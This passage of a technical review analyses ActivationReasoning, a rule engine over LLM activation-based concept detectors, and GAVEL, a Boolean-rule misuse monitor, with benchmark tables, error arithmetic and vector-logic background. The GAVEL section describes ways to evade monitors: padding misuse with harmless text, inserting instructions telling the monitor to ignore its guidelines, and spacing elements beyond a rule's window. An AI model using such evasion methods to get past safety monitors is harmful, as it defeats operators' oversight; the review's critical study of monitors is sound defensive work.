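In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. No combination of truth values makes all the premises true, so none can make them true and a conclusion false. Under the formal definition, the program should now conclude that Alex is wooden, that he isn't wooden, and that he is the Golden Gate Bridge. Forward chaining avoids this because it is incomplete and adds only the conclusions of rules whose conditions are on the list. A user who replaced it with a complete solver to recover modus tollens would also have to decide how the solver should handle inconsistent input.

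The program still has to output "true" or "false", and Helff and colleagues don't specify how it should choose. It could instead return no answer, which might be acceptable in a monitor that passes difficult cases to a person. It could also choose the conclusion with stronger evidence, but the rule engine works with true-or-false atoms, so the program would have to pass the scores from rule to rule. One simple scheme from fuzzy logic gives each conclusion the lowest score among its conditions. If alex scores 0.9 and numpus 0.2, then ¬fast gets 0.9, fast gets 0.2, and the program outputs "true". Probabilistic logic would handle such conflicts more systematically.

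A more routine conflict comes from the question itself. "Alex is not fast" contains the word "fast", so a detector for that concept may well respond. If the program then added fast to its starting atoms, it would contradict the conclusion ¬fast even though the detector made no error. A working implementation has to separate the subject of the question from the property being asked about and register the "not". The published semantics doesn't make these distinctions. The activation matrix also has no obvious place for ¬fast, since it has one row per concept and no negative entries. The accuracy on PrOntoQA suggests that the code handles this somehow, using logic that the paper doesn't describe.

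### Results on three benchmarks

Helff and colleagues tested the system on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using weighted sets of features as detectors. For PrOntoQA, they used 500 problems to find the concepts and 2,000 others for each length of one, three and five hops (steps of deduction). Each version of Rail2Country has 300 test trains, apparently 20 for each of fifteen countries. The published ProverQA scores are all multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which is consistent with 500 problems per difficulty level.

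The base models in the comparison were trained only to continue text, while instruction-tuned models were also trained to follow requests. With chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Self-consistency samples several such chains, four here, and takes the most common answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model and method | PrOntoQA: 1 / 3 / 5 hops | Rail2Country: colours named / similes | ProverQA: easy / medium / hard |
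|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base | 51 / 51 / 50 | 41 / 30 | 44 / 34 / 37 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 71 / 60 / 59 | 53 / 34 | 63 / 55 / 44 |
| Same, rules as a string | 49 / 48 / 51 | 47 / 30 | 50 / 54 / 48 |
| Same, chain-of-thought | 78 / 71 / 60 | 61 / 47 | 75 / 54 / 45 |
| Same, with self-consistency | 92 / 83 / 71 | 91 / 84 | 75 / 64 / 43 |
| Llama 8B, ActivationReasoning | 95 / 96 / 95 | 75 / 63 | 93 / 91 / 71 |
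| Gemma 9B, base | 49 / 48 / 48 | 35 / 26 | 39 / 30 / 26 |
| Gemma 9B, instruction-tuned | 77 / 58 / 55 | 71 / 44 | 64 / 55 / 39 |
| Same, rules as a string | 49 / 48 / 48 | 62 / 55 | 36 / 42 / 34 |
| Same, chain-of-thought | 86 / 64 / 45 | 86 / 69 | 80 / 62 / 48 |
| Same, with self-consistency | 97 / 77 / 60 | 82 / 82 | 81 / 67 / 50 |
| Gemma 9B, ActivationReasoning | 94 / 94 / 94 | 94 / 86 | 94 / 91 / 70 |
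| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 96 / 67 / 62 | 68 / 33 | 75 / 59 / 41 |
| Gemma 27B, instruction-tuned | 91 / 78 / 74 | 61 / 45 | 75 / 69 / 47 |
| GPT-4o | 97 / 74 / 66 | 83 / 69 | 81 / 65 / 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80 / 76 / 64 | 84 / 60 | 66 / 59 / 44 |

Helff and colleagues emphasise ActivationReasoning's gains over base models that do no better than guessing, such as a 44-point gain on one-hop PrOntoQA questions. On the same questions, ActivationReasoning beats Llama with chain-of-thought and self-consistency by only 2.6 points, and loses to Gemma with the same method by 3.4. It is far ahead of every baseline on five-hop questions, and well ahead at every level of ProverQA.

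On Rail2Country, however, Llama with self-consistency beats the Llama version of ActivationReasoning by 16.6 points when the text names the colours and by 21 points when it uses similes. GPT-4o also beats that version in both settings. Only the Gemma version of ActivationReasoning leads. Helff and colleagues still write in their discussion that the system surpasses much larger models in all four experiments. The first version of the paper, from October 2025, didn't include the self-consistency results, and in it they claimed that the system outperformed all the instruction-tuned and chain-of-thought variants. In the later version, they claim that it outperformed "almost all" of them.

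The extra accuracy from sampling requires much more computation. Helff and colleagues report that self-consistency with Llama used about 11 million tokens, against about 2,000 for ActivationReasoning. Each Rail2Country problem took 0.11 seconds with the base model, 0.37 with ActivationReasoning, 1.65 with chain-of-thought, and 15 with the DeepSeek model, a small Llama trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. ActivationReasoning therefore takes about three and a half times as long as the base model, which Helff and colleagues call "only marginally slower", but it is more than four times as fast as a single chain of thought.

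All the baseline models date from 2024 or January 2025, and by late 2026 they are several generations old. The general-purpose models among them, including GPT-4o, also answered without writing out steps in the main comparison. GPT-4o's score of 66.4% on five-hop questions therefore measures how well it could do the deduction without written reasoning, and is a poor guide to what current models can do when they reason at length.

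### Why longer chains don't lower accuracy

If a model takes each step of a deduction correctly with probability $q$, and one wrong step invalidates the deduction, it completes $n$ steps with probability $q^n$. With $q = 0.95$, that is 95% for one step, 86% for three and 77% for five. Most of the baselines show some decline of this kind, but their scores fall no lower than about 50% because a model that fails to follow the deduction can still guess.

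ActivationReasoning has no such decline because the rule engine makes no mistakes and the detectors have the same task at every length. The model receives only the question, and "Alex is not fast" is the same question whether the background connects Alex to ¬fast in one hop or in five. The rules supply intermediate concepts such as vumpus and zumpus, so no detector has to find them. If $d$ is the probability of reading the question correctly and $s$ the probability that the model then outputs the program's verdict, accuracy is roughly $d \cdot s$, which does not depend on $n$.

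The program conveys its verdict by steering the model. For PrOntoQA, Helff and colleagues selected one steering vector for "true" and one for "false" by hand, and the program adds the appropriate one to the model's activations. Their tests of different settings on Gemma support the view that the errors arise outside the deduction. At any given setting, accuracy for the three lengths differed by at most 2.9 points, while changing only the steering strength moved accuracy between 33% and 94%. Some of these scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because the steered model often produced something other than "true" or "false". If a user only wanted the right answer, the program could print its verdict without steering the model.

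The results for individual countries in Rail2Country support the same conclusion. Both models detected named colours perfectly and used the same rules, yet accuracy was 74.7% with Llama and 93.7% with Gemma. ActivationReasoning made the models worse on some countries. Llama alone identified every Egyptian and every Spanish train, but only 35% of each with ActivationReasoning. Gemma's accuracy on German trains fell from 100% to 15% when the colours were named, but was 90% when similes described them, which should make the task harder. Exact deduction from correctly detected colours can't produce this pattern. Steering is the most likely cause, because its settings differed slightly between the two versions of the task.

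### The order of colours on a flag

In Rail2Country the order of the cars matters. A train with blue, white and red cars comes from France, and one with red, white and blue cars comes from the Netherlands. Helff and colleagues print these rules as

blue ∧ white ∧ red → France

red ∧ white ∧ blue → Netherlands

The connective ∧ ignores order, so the two conditions are true in the same cases, and a program that applied the rules as printed would derive both countries or neither. The order of the colours is easy to mix up, and the paper's main text gives red–white–blue as the example for France. Italy, Hungary and Bulgaria also share one set of colours.

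Repeating a color under ∧ does not change the condition either. Austria's condition, red ∧ white ∧ red, is equivalent to red ∧ white, so every French train also satisfies it. A French train satisfies the conditions for five countries: France, the Netherlands, Austria (red and white), Argentina (blue and white) and Mongolia (red and blue).

A tie-breaking rule, such as preferring the country whose condition includes the most colours, could remove some of this ambiguity. But the fifteen flags have only twelve distinct sets of colours. If the test includes the same number of trains for each country, a program that ignores the order of the colours can correctly identify at most 12 out of every 15 trains, or 80%.

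The Gemma version reached 93.7%, so some part of the system must use order. The Llama version's results support the same conclusion despite its lower average, since it identified every Italian, Hungarian and Bulgarian train. It seems unlikely that Gemma itself breaks the ties after being steered towards several countries at once, because without ActivationReasoning it got every Dutch, Hungarian and Bulgarian train wrong, even with the colour codes in its prompt.

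The paper doesn't explain how the method accounts for the order of the colours. The activation matrix still contains token positions, so the program could check which colour comes first. The rules in the code could also use more specific atoms, such as "the first car is blue". Either would work, but it would go beyond the printed rules and the formal semantics, and an auditor who had only those would predict the wrong behaviour for a French train.

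### Supplied rules

The comparison between ActivationReasoning and the baselines changes two things at once. The baselines received the background as text and had to reason over it themselves, while ActivationReasoning received it as ready-made rules and used a solver.

Turning text into rules is a substantial part of these tasks, and the ProverQA example shows why. One sentence of the problem states that, for all cats, a good tracker will help its owner and receive rewards. The problem also states that Snuggles is a good tracker, but never that Snuggles is a cat. The formula supplied to the solver reads

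$$\forall x\,\big(\text{good\_tracker}(x) \to (\text{help\_owner}(x) \wedge \text{receive\_rewards}(x))\big)$$

where $\forall x$ means "for every individual $x$". The condition about cats has disappeared, and it follows at once that Snuggles helps her owner. This is surely the intended reading, but a baseline model had to work it out, and a very literal one might have answered "uncertain".

The system had a further advantage on ProverQA. In the first version of the paper, Helff and colleagues explain that the training data lacked some of the necessary concepts, so they extracted every proposition from the dataset and used each one to find the matching features. The detectors therefore had at least one example of every proposition they would need. This setup is reasonable for testing the rule engine, but it doesn't show how well the system would handle a proposition it hadn't seen before.

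As a control, Helff and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned models the same structured rules as ActivationReasoning, written as a Python dictionary. On PrOntoQA both models fell to about 50%, well below their scores with ordinary text. Results on other tasks were mixed. Gemma improved from 43.7% to 54.7% on similes but fell from 64.2% to 35.8% on easy ProverQA problems. The control shows that having the rules doesn't by itself explain ActivationReasoning's advantage. But the models often did worse with the dictionary than with plain sentences, so the control partly measures how well a small model handles an awkward format. They don't report results for the more favourable combination of structured rules and chain-of-thought.

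A comparison that isolates the contribution of the activations would keep the rules, solver and problems the same but take the atoms from the text. For PrOntoQA, a few lines of code could search the question for "Alex", "not" and "fast". Given correct rules, the solver should then answer nearly every question correctly, compared with 93–96% for ActivationReasoning. The same applies to Rail2Country when the text names the colours, because a program can find the colour words and record their order. On these two tests, reading atoms from activations seems to add a source of error and no benefit.

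A second language model could parse less regular language. Logic-LM, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to translate the whole problem into formal logic, then passes the result to a solver. It therefore has to produce the rules that ActivationReasoning is given. A fair comparison would give both systems the same input, either the text alone or the text with its rules. Helff and colleagues suggest that language models could propose candidate rules in future, which would bring ActivationReasoning closer to Logic-LM.

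The similes are the best evidence for using activations, because a search for colour words would miss "painted like a tomato". A language model could translate the phrase into "red", but that would take an extra call for each text, so the likely advantage of ActivationReasoning is speed. The case would be stronger if the model represented a concept that neither its input nor its output expressed, because no parser could recover it, but none of the three reasoning benchmarks includes such a concept.

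## Boolean rules that monitor a model as it writes

A monitor has more reason to read activations than a question-answering program does, because someone misusing a model may disguise their wording. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks, at every token, Boolean rules built with "and", "or" and "not". Each rule leads directly from detected concepts to an action, such as stopping the model, without deriving new concepts as ActivationReasoning does.

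### Cognitive elements

GAVEL's atoms are "cognitive elements", interpretable units of model behaviour that can be present at a token. The 23 elements are seven directives to the user (such as Click or Buy), three tasks (such as Create Content), six behaviours (such as Threaten) and seven topics. Despite the name "cognitive element", a topic such as Taxation is the same kind of atom as Bridge.

For each element, GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short example texts. When the monitored model only read these texts, its activations matched the intended element weakly. Rozenfeld and colleagues therefore told the model to think about the element, for example "making threats", while revising the text, and recorded the activations at the tokens it generated. Detectors trained on these activations were more accurate. But a model told to think about threats isn't necessarily making one, so the detector may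 also respond to discussions of threats.

The system records the outputs of the attention blocks. In Mistral-7B, the best results came from layers 13 to 26, and the system joins the outputs of these layers into one long vector $r_t$ for each token. Across the nine kinds of misuse described below, the average detection rate was 95.5% with attention outputs and 82.3% with values from inside the MLP blocks. More than half of that difference comes from racism, for which the detection rate was 100% with attention outputs and 31% with MLP values.

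A small recurrent network, which processes tokens in sequence and carries information forward, then maps the vector to 23 probabilities:

$$\hat y_t = g(r_t) \in [0,1]^{23}$$

The probabilities don't have to sum to one, so several elements can be present at the same token. The network adds 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that Mistral takes per token.

In training, each example is labeled with one element and counts as a negative example for the other 22. Rozenfeld and colleagues therefore don't need to collect examples of every combination, but some labels are wrong. For example, "You will regret this unless you pay me" is labeled as a threat but is also a demand for money. They report that 54% of the detected misuse dialogues had tokens with several active elements. This shows that the detector can flag several elements at once, but not that each flag was correct.

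### From tokens to a rule

Elements come and go as the model writes, so GAVEL evaluates its rules over a window of the last $N$ tokens. The presence vector $s_t$ has one entry per element:

$$s_t[c] = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \hat y_i[c] \ge \tau_c \ \text{ for some } i \text{ with } \max(1,\, t-N+1) \le i \le t$$

and 0 otherwise, where $\tau_c$ is the element's threshold. In most of the experiments the window covers the whole conversation.

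The rule for phishing, which means luring people into clicking malicious links or giving away information, is

Create Content ∧ (Click ∨ Provide ∨ Personal Information)

Suppose a user asks for an email that appears to come from a bank. Create Content becomes true as the model starts the email. When the model writes an instruction to follow a link, Click also becomes true, and the rule fires at that token.

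Rozenfeld and colleagues also print this rule in a readable syntax that is supposed to translate exactly into the formula, but the readable version has "grant" where the formula has Provide. Grant covers requests for permissions, such as remote access to a computer, while Provide covers requests for information. An email that asks only for remote access would therefore satisfy the readable version but not the formula. The mismatch is probably a slip, and it is easy to find because the rule is explicit, but it means that an auditor has to check the formula that actually runs.

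The rule is broad as well. A charity's newsletter with a link to its website satisfies it, because nothing in the formula requires deception.

When a rule fires, the system can stop the model, replace the output with a prepared response, or steer the activations. In conference slides, also titled *GAVEL*, Pankajakshan, Zloczower and colleagues (2026) give examples where some combinations only raise an alert and others end the conversation. The published experiments measure only detection.

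The rule language allows "not", but none of the nine published rules uses it. When the window covers the whole conversation, a rule without negation therefore stays true once it becomes true. A rule with negation could fire too early. For example, the earlier rule Slur ∧ ¬Educational → Hate would fire at the slur even if the educational context came a sentence later.

### Results on nine kinds of misuse

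The rules cover phishing, SQL injection (malicious database commands), support for delusions, anti-LGBTQ content, racism, election propaganda, and tax, romance and e-commerce scams. For each category, GPT-4.1 generated 150 misuse dialogues and 500 harmless ones on related subjects, and GPT-5 checked them. The harmless dialogues for racism, for example, include questions about the history of ethnic groups. Rozenfeld and colleagues set aside 50 misuse dialogues per category to help choose the thresholds.

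The table compares GAVEL with the systems most relevant to its claims. Like GAVEL, the activation classifier reads attention outputs, but it learns each misuse category as a whole, from 1,000 dialogues. The other three are moderation tools from Meta, OpenAI and Google that read only the text. AUC is the probability that a random misuse dialogue scores higher than a random harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5. All columns except the last show averages over the nine categories.

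| Method | AUC | Balanced accuracy | Misuse detected | False alarms, related dialogues | False alarms, UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 94% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Activation classifier | 0.97 | 0.92 | 91% | 7% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 79% | 3% | 1% |
| OpenAI Moderator | 0.69 | 0.69 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Perspective | 0.53 | 0.55 | 13% | 2% | 5% |

Llama Guard's reported balanced accuracy doesn't match its reported detection and false-alarm rates, which would give 0.88. OpenAI's tool has a low average mostly because of its limited scope. It matched GAVEL on racist and anti-LGBTQ content, with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.99 on both, but detected no election propaganda and none of the three scams.

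The activation classifier is the fairest baseline for testing whether splitting misuse into elements helps. It falls behind mainly on phishing, where it raised false alarms on 35% of the harmless dialogues, and on elections, where it missed 38% of the misuse. Both systems average about 0.96 balanced accuracy on the other seven categories, and the classifier does better on tax scams and SQL injection. The classifier was also trained only on misuse dialogues. Training on harmless dialogues about phishing might have helped it distinguish them from misuse, although Legilimens, another baseline, trained on 9,000 harmless dialogues and still raised false alarms on 70% of the related harmless dialogues. That comparison is loose because Legilimens ran on the older Llama 2.

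The last column shows how often each method flagged text from UltraChat, a collection of instruction-style conversations not specifically related to these kinds of misuse. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of the sample, the highest rate of the ten methods tested. It flagged only 0.8% of dialogues from DialogSum, a collection of everyday conversations.

This may be partly because false alarms add up over the nine rules, as they do over the fourteen harm categories of BeaverTails. A rate of 1% per rule would be enough to explain the overall rate. Instruction-style conversations also contain many requests for articles and emails, and Create Content is a condition in four of the rules. Whatever the cause, the near-zero rate on related dialogues isn't a good estimate for general use, which is a problem for a system whose main claimed advantage is precision.

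Even the rate on related dialogues is less certain than the table suggests. For e-commerce scams it is 0% in the main results, 4% in a comparison with GPT-4, and 14% in the comparison of attention outputs with MLP values. Rozenfeld and colleagues don't explain why these figures differ.

GPT-4.1 generated both the texts that train the detectors and the dialogues that test them. If it writes threats in a distinctive style, detectors that have learned that style will score higher on these tests than on threats from other writers. Mistral also processed replies written by GPT-4.1 rather than its own. In deployment, the monitored model would write the scam itself, and its activations might differ.

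Some results support the idea that the detectors respond to meaning. Trained on English texts, GAVEL detected 83% to 98% of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin across four categories, with a false-alarm rate of at most 2%. Rozenfeld and colleagues also used samples from three existing benchmarks to run an automated tool that writes elements, rules and training texts. The resulting monitors detected 76% of phishing, 97% of political risks, and 91% and 98% of two kinds of hate speech. The researchers report no false-alarm rates for these monitors, which could have reached high detection rates by flagging harmless text too.

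### Comparison with a model that reads the text

GPT-4, instructed to look for the nine kinds of misuse in the text, detected 94% of cases on average with the rule definitions and 92% without them. GAVEL also detected 94%. GPT-4 flagged 30% of the harmless election dialogues when it had the definitions and none when it didn't. The election rule is Create Content ∧ Electoral Politics, which is true of any harmless article about an election, so GPT-4 may have applied the rule as written. GAVEL flagged 1% of the same dialogues, which suggests that its detectors respond to something narrower than their names imply. This reduces false alarms here, but a person reading the rule would expect many more.

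Rozenfeld and colleagues then disguised the misuse. When they mixed it with large amounts of harmless text, GPT-4's average detection rate fell to 23%, while GAVEL's stayed at 94%. When they inserted instructions telling the monitor to ignore its guidelines, GPT-4's rate was 56% and GAVEL's was again 94%. When the writing model was told to avoid detection, GPT-4's rate was 84% and GAVEL's was 95%, but GAVEL's rate for tax scams dropped from 86% to 71%.

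The first two attacks suit GAVEL particularly well because its detector doesn't follow instructions and its window covers the whole conversation, so added text can't remove an earlier detection. Added text can cause new false detections, though, and the test includes no harmless dialogues padded the same way. GPT-4 is also a weak baseline by now. None of the attacks targets the detector itself. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave to future work attacks that obtain a scam without activating the elements in its rule.

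Their test of covert advertising comes closest to a concept that the text doesn't openly express. A model promotes a medical service while pretending to give neutral advice. GAVEL detected 73% of 250 such dialogues, with one false alarm in 100 harmless ones, and GPT-4 detected 24% with none. The rule was

Healthcare ∧ (Being Deceptive ∨ Promoting) ∧ (Build Trust ∨ Role Playing)

Because the rule uses "or", the result doesn't show which element triggered the rule. If it was Promoting, the detector may have picked up sales language that GPT-4 considered acceptable rather than a hidden intention.

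### How errors combine

The longest published rule is the one for romance scams:

Engage Emotionally ∧ (Buy ∨ Click ∨ Download ∨ Go Somewhere ∨ Grant ∨ Provide ∨ Send ∨ Payment Tools) ∧ (Build Trust ∨ Masquerade as Human)

Suppose each of these eleven atoms is falsely true in 5% of harmless conversations, and that the errors are independent. The group of eight is then true in $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%, of conversations, and the group of two in just under 10%. The whole rule fires with probability

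$$0.05 \times (1 - 0.95^8) \times (1 - 0.95^2) \approx 0.0016$$

That is 0.16%, or about one conversation in 600, even though the rule contains eleven mediocre detectors. This low rate is the best argument for using conjunctions in a monitor.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. An affectionate chat could easily mislead the detectors for emotional engagement, trust and human persona all at once. Without the assumption, the separate error rates give only bounds:

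$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(A_i) - (k-1)\Big) \;\le\; P(A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_k) \;\le\; \min_i P(A_i)$$

The upper bound holds because a conjunction can't be true more often than its rarest part. For the romance rule, the false-alarm rate can range from 0% to 5%. It reaches 5% if all the detectors fail on the same conversations, which is about thirty times the rate for independent errors. An operator therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate of the complete rule.

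Conjunctions also make misuse easier to miss. If a scam satisfies three conditions and the system detects each with probability 90%, it detects all three 73% of the time if the detections are independent, and between 70% and 90% of the time otherwise. Joining alternatives with "or" gives the system more chances to detect a scam, but also more chances to raise a false alarm.

A rule can also raise a false alarm when every atom is detected correctly. For example, a companion chatbot might play a human character, flatter the user and suggest a walk in the park. Engage Emotionally, Masquerade as Human and Go Somewhere would all be true, so the rule would fire. Better detectors would not prevent this.

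### Errors over a long conversation

A window over the whole conversation turns rare token-level errors into common ones. If a detector fires falsely at one token in 10,000, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false detection in 5,000 tokens is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{5000} \approx 39\%$$

To reduce the 39% figure to 1%, the detector could make only about two errors per million tokens. Real errors probably occur in runs, since neighbouring tokens have similar contexts. At the same per-token error rate, this clustering makes the true figure lower than 39%.

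A shorter window reduces false alarms when a rule requires several elements. With two such detectors and a window covering all 5,000 tokens, both will have fired falsely by the end of about 15% of conversations. Requiring the two errors to fall within 200 tokens of each other lowers this to about 2%.

A 200-token window can miss misuse that develops slowly. A romance scam may establish trust in the first exchange and mention money in the fifteenth, too far apart for the window to contain both. An attacker who knew the window's length could also separate the two with harmless text. Rozenfeld and colleagues suggest adaptive windows but don't test any.

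### Graded versions of "and"

To let operators adjust a rule's sensitivity, Rozenfeld and colleagues also define a continuous score for a conjunction, which keeps the information that thresholds discard. It is the geometric mean of the $k$ probabilities:

$$S = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i\Big)^{1/k}$$

Two common alternatives are the minimum, as in the fuzzy-logic scheme for contradictory conclusions, and the plain product, which is the probability of the conjunction if the atoms are independent.

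| Scores | Minimum | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

Rozenfeld and colleagues claim that their score drops "precipitously" when any required element is missing. If one of three elements drops from 0.9 to 0.1 while the others stay at 0.9, the combined score falls from 0.90 to 0.43, which is still higher than for a conversation with moderate evidence for all three. The 0.43 also can't be the probability that all three elements are present, because that probability can't exceed 0.10, however the elements depend on each other.

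For a rule with a fixed number of conditions, the geometric mean and the product rank conversations in the same order, since one is an increasing function of the other, so they have the same AUC. The geometric mean makes scores easier to compare between rules of different lengths, because three scores of 0.9 have a geometric mean of 0.9.

The geometric mean breaks some laws of propositional logic. Adding a condition that is always true should change nothing, but combining a score of 0.1 with a score of 1 gives 0.32. The grouping of conditions should not matter either, but scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43 when combined all at once and 0.30 when the two scores of 0.9 are combined first. The minimum satisfies both laws and also leaves a score unchanged when a condition is repeated. The product satisfies both laws but changes the score when a condition is repeated, since 0.9 combined with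 itself becomes 0.81.

The published formula covers only pure conjunctions, but six of the nine rules also contain "or". Rozenfeld and colleagues plot results for all nine rules without defining a graded "or".

### Arguments for and against explicit rules

Rozenfeld and colleagues reproduce a conversation about databases that best illustrates the case for precision. An assistant explains that a query might return arbitrary results, and the baselines flag the conversation as malicious. GAVEL doesn't, because its rule requires both that the model write a query and that the SQL be malformed or illogical. But that rule could miss an injection attack written in well-formed SQL. A rule covers only the misuse its author anticipated. The e-commerce rule, for instance, requires personal information, payment tools and a directive, so a fake shop that asks for a gift card and no personal details could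 pass.

An explicit rule is also easier to audit. When it fires, an operator can see the formula and the tokens at which each element was detected. If charity newsletters cause too many alarms, the operator can remove Click from the phishing rule without retraining anything, which isn't possible with a classifier trained on phishing as a whole.

Operators can revise a rule without retraining only if they use the existing elements, though. An operator might prefer to keep Click and also require that the email impersonate an organisation. None of the 23 elements covers impersonating an organisation, so the operator would need new example texts, a retrained detector and a new threshold. The rule for covert medical advertising needed four elements outside the original list.

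Part of the difficulty is deciding how broad the elements should be. Broad elements cause the same false alarms as broad categories, while very specific elements each cover fewer cases, so many are needed. Rozenfeld and colleagues recommend starting from a concrete kind of misuse, such as a financial phone scam, and defining a few elements for it.

Someone also has to decide what to prohibit. The election rule forbids content about electoral politics whether or not it is propaganda, which may suit a company's customer-service assistant but not a newspaper's writing tool. Rozenfeld and colleagues answer that each operator can choose and edit rules, and that language models can write them. Even when a model writes a rule, a person still has to judge whether it expresses the policy.

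They hope that users will share rules as security teams share signatures for Snort and YARA, two programs that recognise attacks and malware. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals*, a brief on GAVEL's presentation at the 2026 Black Hat security conference, describes GAVEL as still a research project. GAVEL rules are also less portable than Snort signatures. A Snort signature specifies patterns in network traffic, so it matches the same traffic wherever it runs. A GAVEL rule specifies only the names of elements, and each operator trains the detectors for a particular model, so two operators can install the same rule and get alarms on different conversations.

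## And, or and not as operations on vectors and matrices

ActivationReasoning and GAVEL turn each concept into a truth value or a score, then combine the results. Researchers can also apply "and", "or" and "not" earlier, to the directions, regions or matrices that represent the concepts. "Bridge and not Dentistry" then becomes a new direction, region or matrix, which they can use for detection or steering without collecting examples of the combination. Whether such an operation should be called "and" or "not" depends on which laws of logic it satisfies.

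### Subspaces

A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin. In 1936 Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed a logic for quantum mechanics in which each statement corresponds to a subspace and is true of the vectors that lie in it. "And" is the intersection of two subspaces. "Or" is their span, which contains every sum of a vector from one and a vector from the other. "Not" is the orthogonal complement, the set of all vectors perpendicular to the subspace.

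Widdows (2003), in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*, used this kind of negation in a search engine. Someone who searches for "web NOT internet" probably wants spiders. A conventional engine discards documents that contain the word "internet", but it keeps documents about computer networks that happen to use other words. Widdows instead changed the vector for "web" so that it became perpendicular to the vector for "internet". For vectors of length one, the operation is

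$$a \text{ NOT } b = a - (a \cdot b)\, b$$

The same formula removes a concept from an activation, but it also weakens any concept whose direction overlaps with the removed one. Suppose the directions for River and Bridge have a cosine of 0.6. Removing Bridge from a River vector of length one leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$. This vector no longer points exactly along the River direction, so a detector that measures along that direction gives an even lower score of $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. With a threshold of 0.7, River counts as false after Bridge is removed.

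Superposition makes some overlap between directions unavoidable. Removing one direction whose overlap with River is 0.016 barely shortens River, but removing a thousand such directions, all mutually perpendicular, leaves it at 86% of its original length.

Lewis (2020) objects that a word and its negation become different kinds of thing. In a 300-dimensional space, a word is a single vector, but its negation, the orthogonal complement, is a 299-dimensional subspace. Widdows's formula therefore gives a vector for "web NOT internet" but none for "NOT internet" alone. The complement also fits everyday negation poorly. A person who says "that's not a bridge" often means that it is something similar, such as a viaduct. Yet removing the bridge direction takes more from a viaduct vector close to the bridge vector than from most other vectors.

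### Why distributivity fails

In propositional logic, "D and (A or B)" is equivalent to "(D and A) or (D and B)". This is the distributive law, and it fails for subspaces in two dimensions. Let A be the horizontal axis, B the vertical axis and D the diagonal between them. The span of A and B is the whole plane, so its intersection with D is D. But D meets each axis only at the origin:

$$D \wedge (A \vee B) = D, \qquad (D \wedge A) \vee (D \wedge B) = \{0\}$$

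If A is the horizontal axis and B is the vertical axis, a vector on the diagonal satisfies "A or B" without satisfying either, so reasoning by cases is no longer sound. The vertical axis is also the complement of the horizontal one, so "A or not A" is true of every vector in the plane, although most lie on neither axis.

Modus ponens can fail too. Propositional logic treats A → D as equivalent to ¬A ∨ D. If A is the horizontal axis and D is the diagonal, as before, then ¬A ∨ D is the span of the vertical axis and the diagonal. That span is the whole plane, so A → D is true of every vector. A vector on the horizontal axis then satisfies A and A → D but not D. Quantum logicians can repair this by defining A → D as ¬A ∨ (A ∧ D). But then A → D is the vertical axis, while its contrapositive, ¬D → ¬A, is the diagonal. A user could therefore no longer swap a rule for its contrapositive to remedy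 forward chaining's lack of modus tollens.

Other classical laws still hold. Negating a subspace twice gives the original subspace, A ∧ A equals A, and de Morgan's laws hold, so A ∧ B equals ¬(¬A ∨ ¬B). Distributivity also holds if every subspace is spanned by axes from one perpendicular set, because each subspace then corresponds to a set of axes and the operations become ordinary set operations. But a network in superposition represents more concepts than there are perpendicular axes, so its subspace logic can't be perfectly classical for all of them.

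Membership in a subspace is also an awkward test for whether a concept is present. An activation that is a sum of many concept vectors almost never lies exactly on the line for any one of them. A line also contains the opposite of each of its vectors, so it can't distinguish two concepts whose vectors point in opposite directions. Researchers therefore use subspaces mostly to remove or keep parts of an activation, and use thresholds to decide whether a concept is present.

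### Half-spaces and formal concepts

A direction with a threshold divides the space into two half-spaces, one where the score reaches the threshold and one where it doesn't. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes that language models represent attributes such as "can fly" as half-spaces, and concepts such as "bird" as regions where several attributes hold together. If attribute $m$ has direction $d_m$ and threshold $\tau_m$, the region for a set of attributes $Y$ is

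$$\mathcal{R}(Y) = \{\, v : v \cdot d_m \ge \tau_m \ \text{ for all } m \in Y \,\}$$

Ordinary set operations on such regions obey every law of propositional logic, because each point is either inside or outside a region. But the result may be a different kind of region. "Canine and pet" is again an intersection of half-spaces. Its negation, which contains everything that isn't a canine and everything that isn't a pet, generally isn't one, and neither is "canine or pet".

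Xiong turns to formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics whose operations always return a concept of the same kind. It starts from a table of objects and attributes, such as this invented one:

| | Canine | Pet | Hunts in packs | Hunts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | yes | yes | no | no |
| wolf | yes | no | yes | no |
| fox | yes | no | no | yes |
| cat | no | yes | no | yes |

For a set of objects $X$, let $X'$ be the attributes they all share. For a set of attributes $Y$, let $Y'$ be the objects that have all of them. A formal concept is a pair $(X, Y)$ with $X' = Y$ and $Y' = X$. For example, {dog} with {canine, pet} is a formal concept, because the dog has exactly those attributes and no other object has both. The pair {dog, wolf} with {canine} isn't one, because the fox is also a canine.

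The meet of two concepts behaves like "and" because it contains the objects they have in common. The concept for canines contains the dog, the wolf and the fox, and the concept for pets contains the dog and the cat, so their meet contains only the dog.

The join is the smallest formal concept that contains both. To find it, take the objects of both concepts, list the attributes they all share, and collect every object with those attributes:

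$$(X_1, Y_1) \vee (X_2, Y_2) = \big((X_1 \cup X_2)'',\ Y_1 \cap Y_2\big)$$

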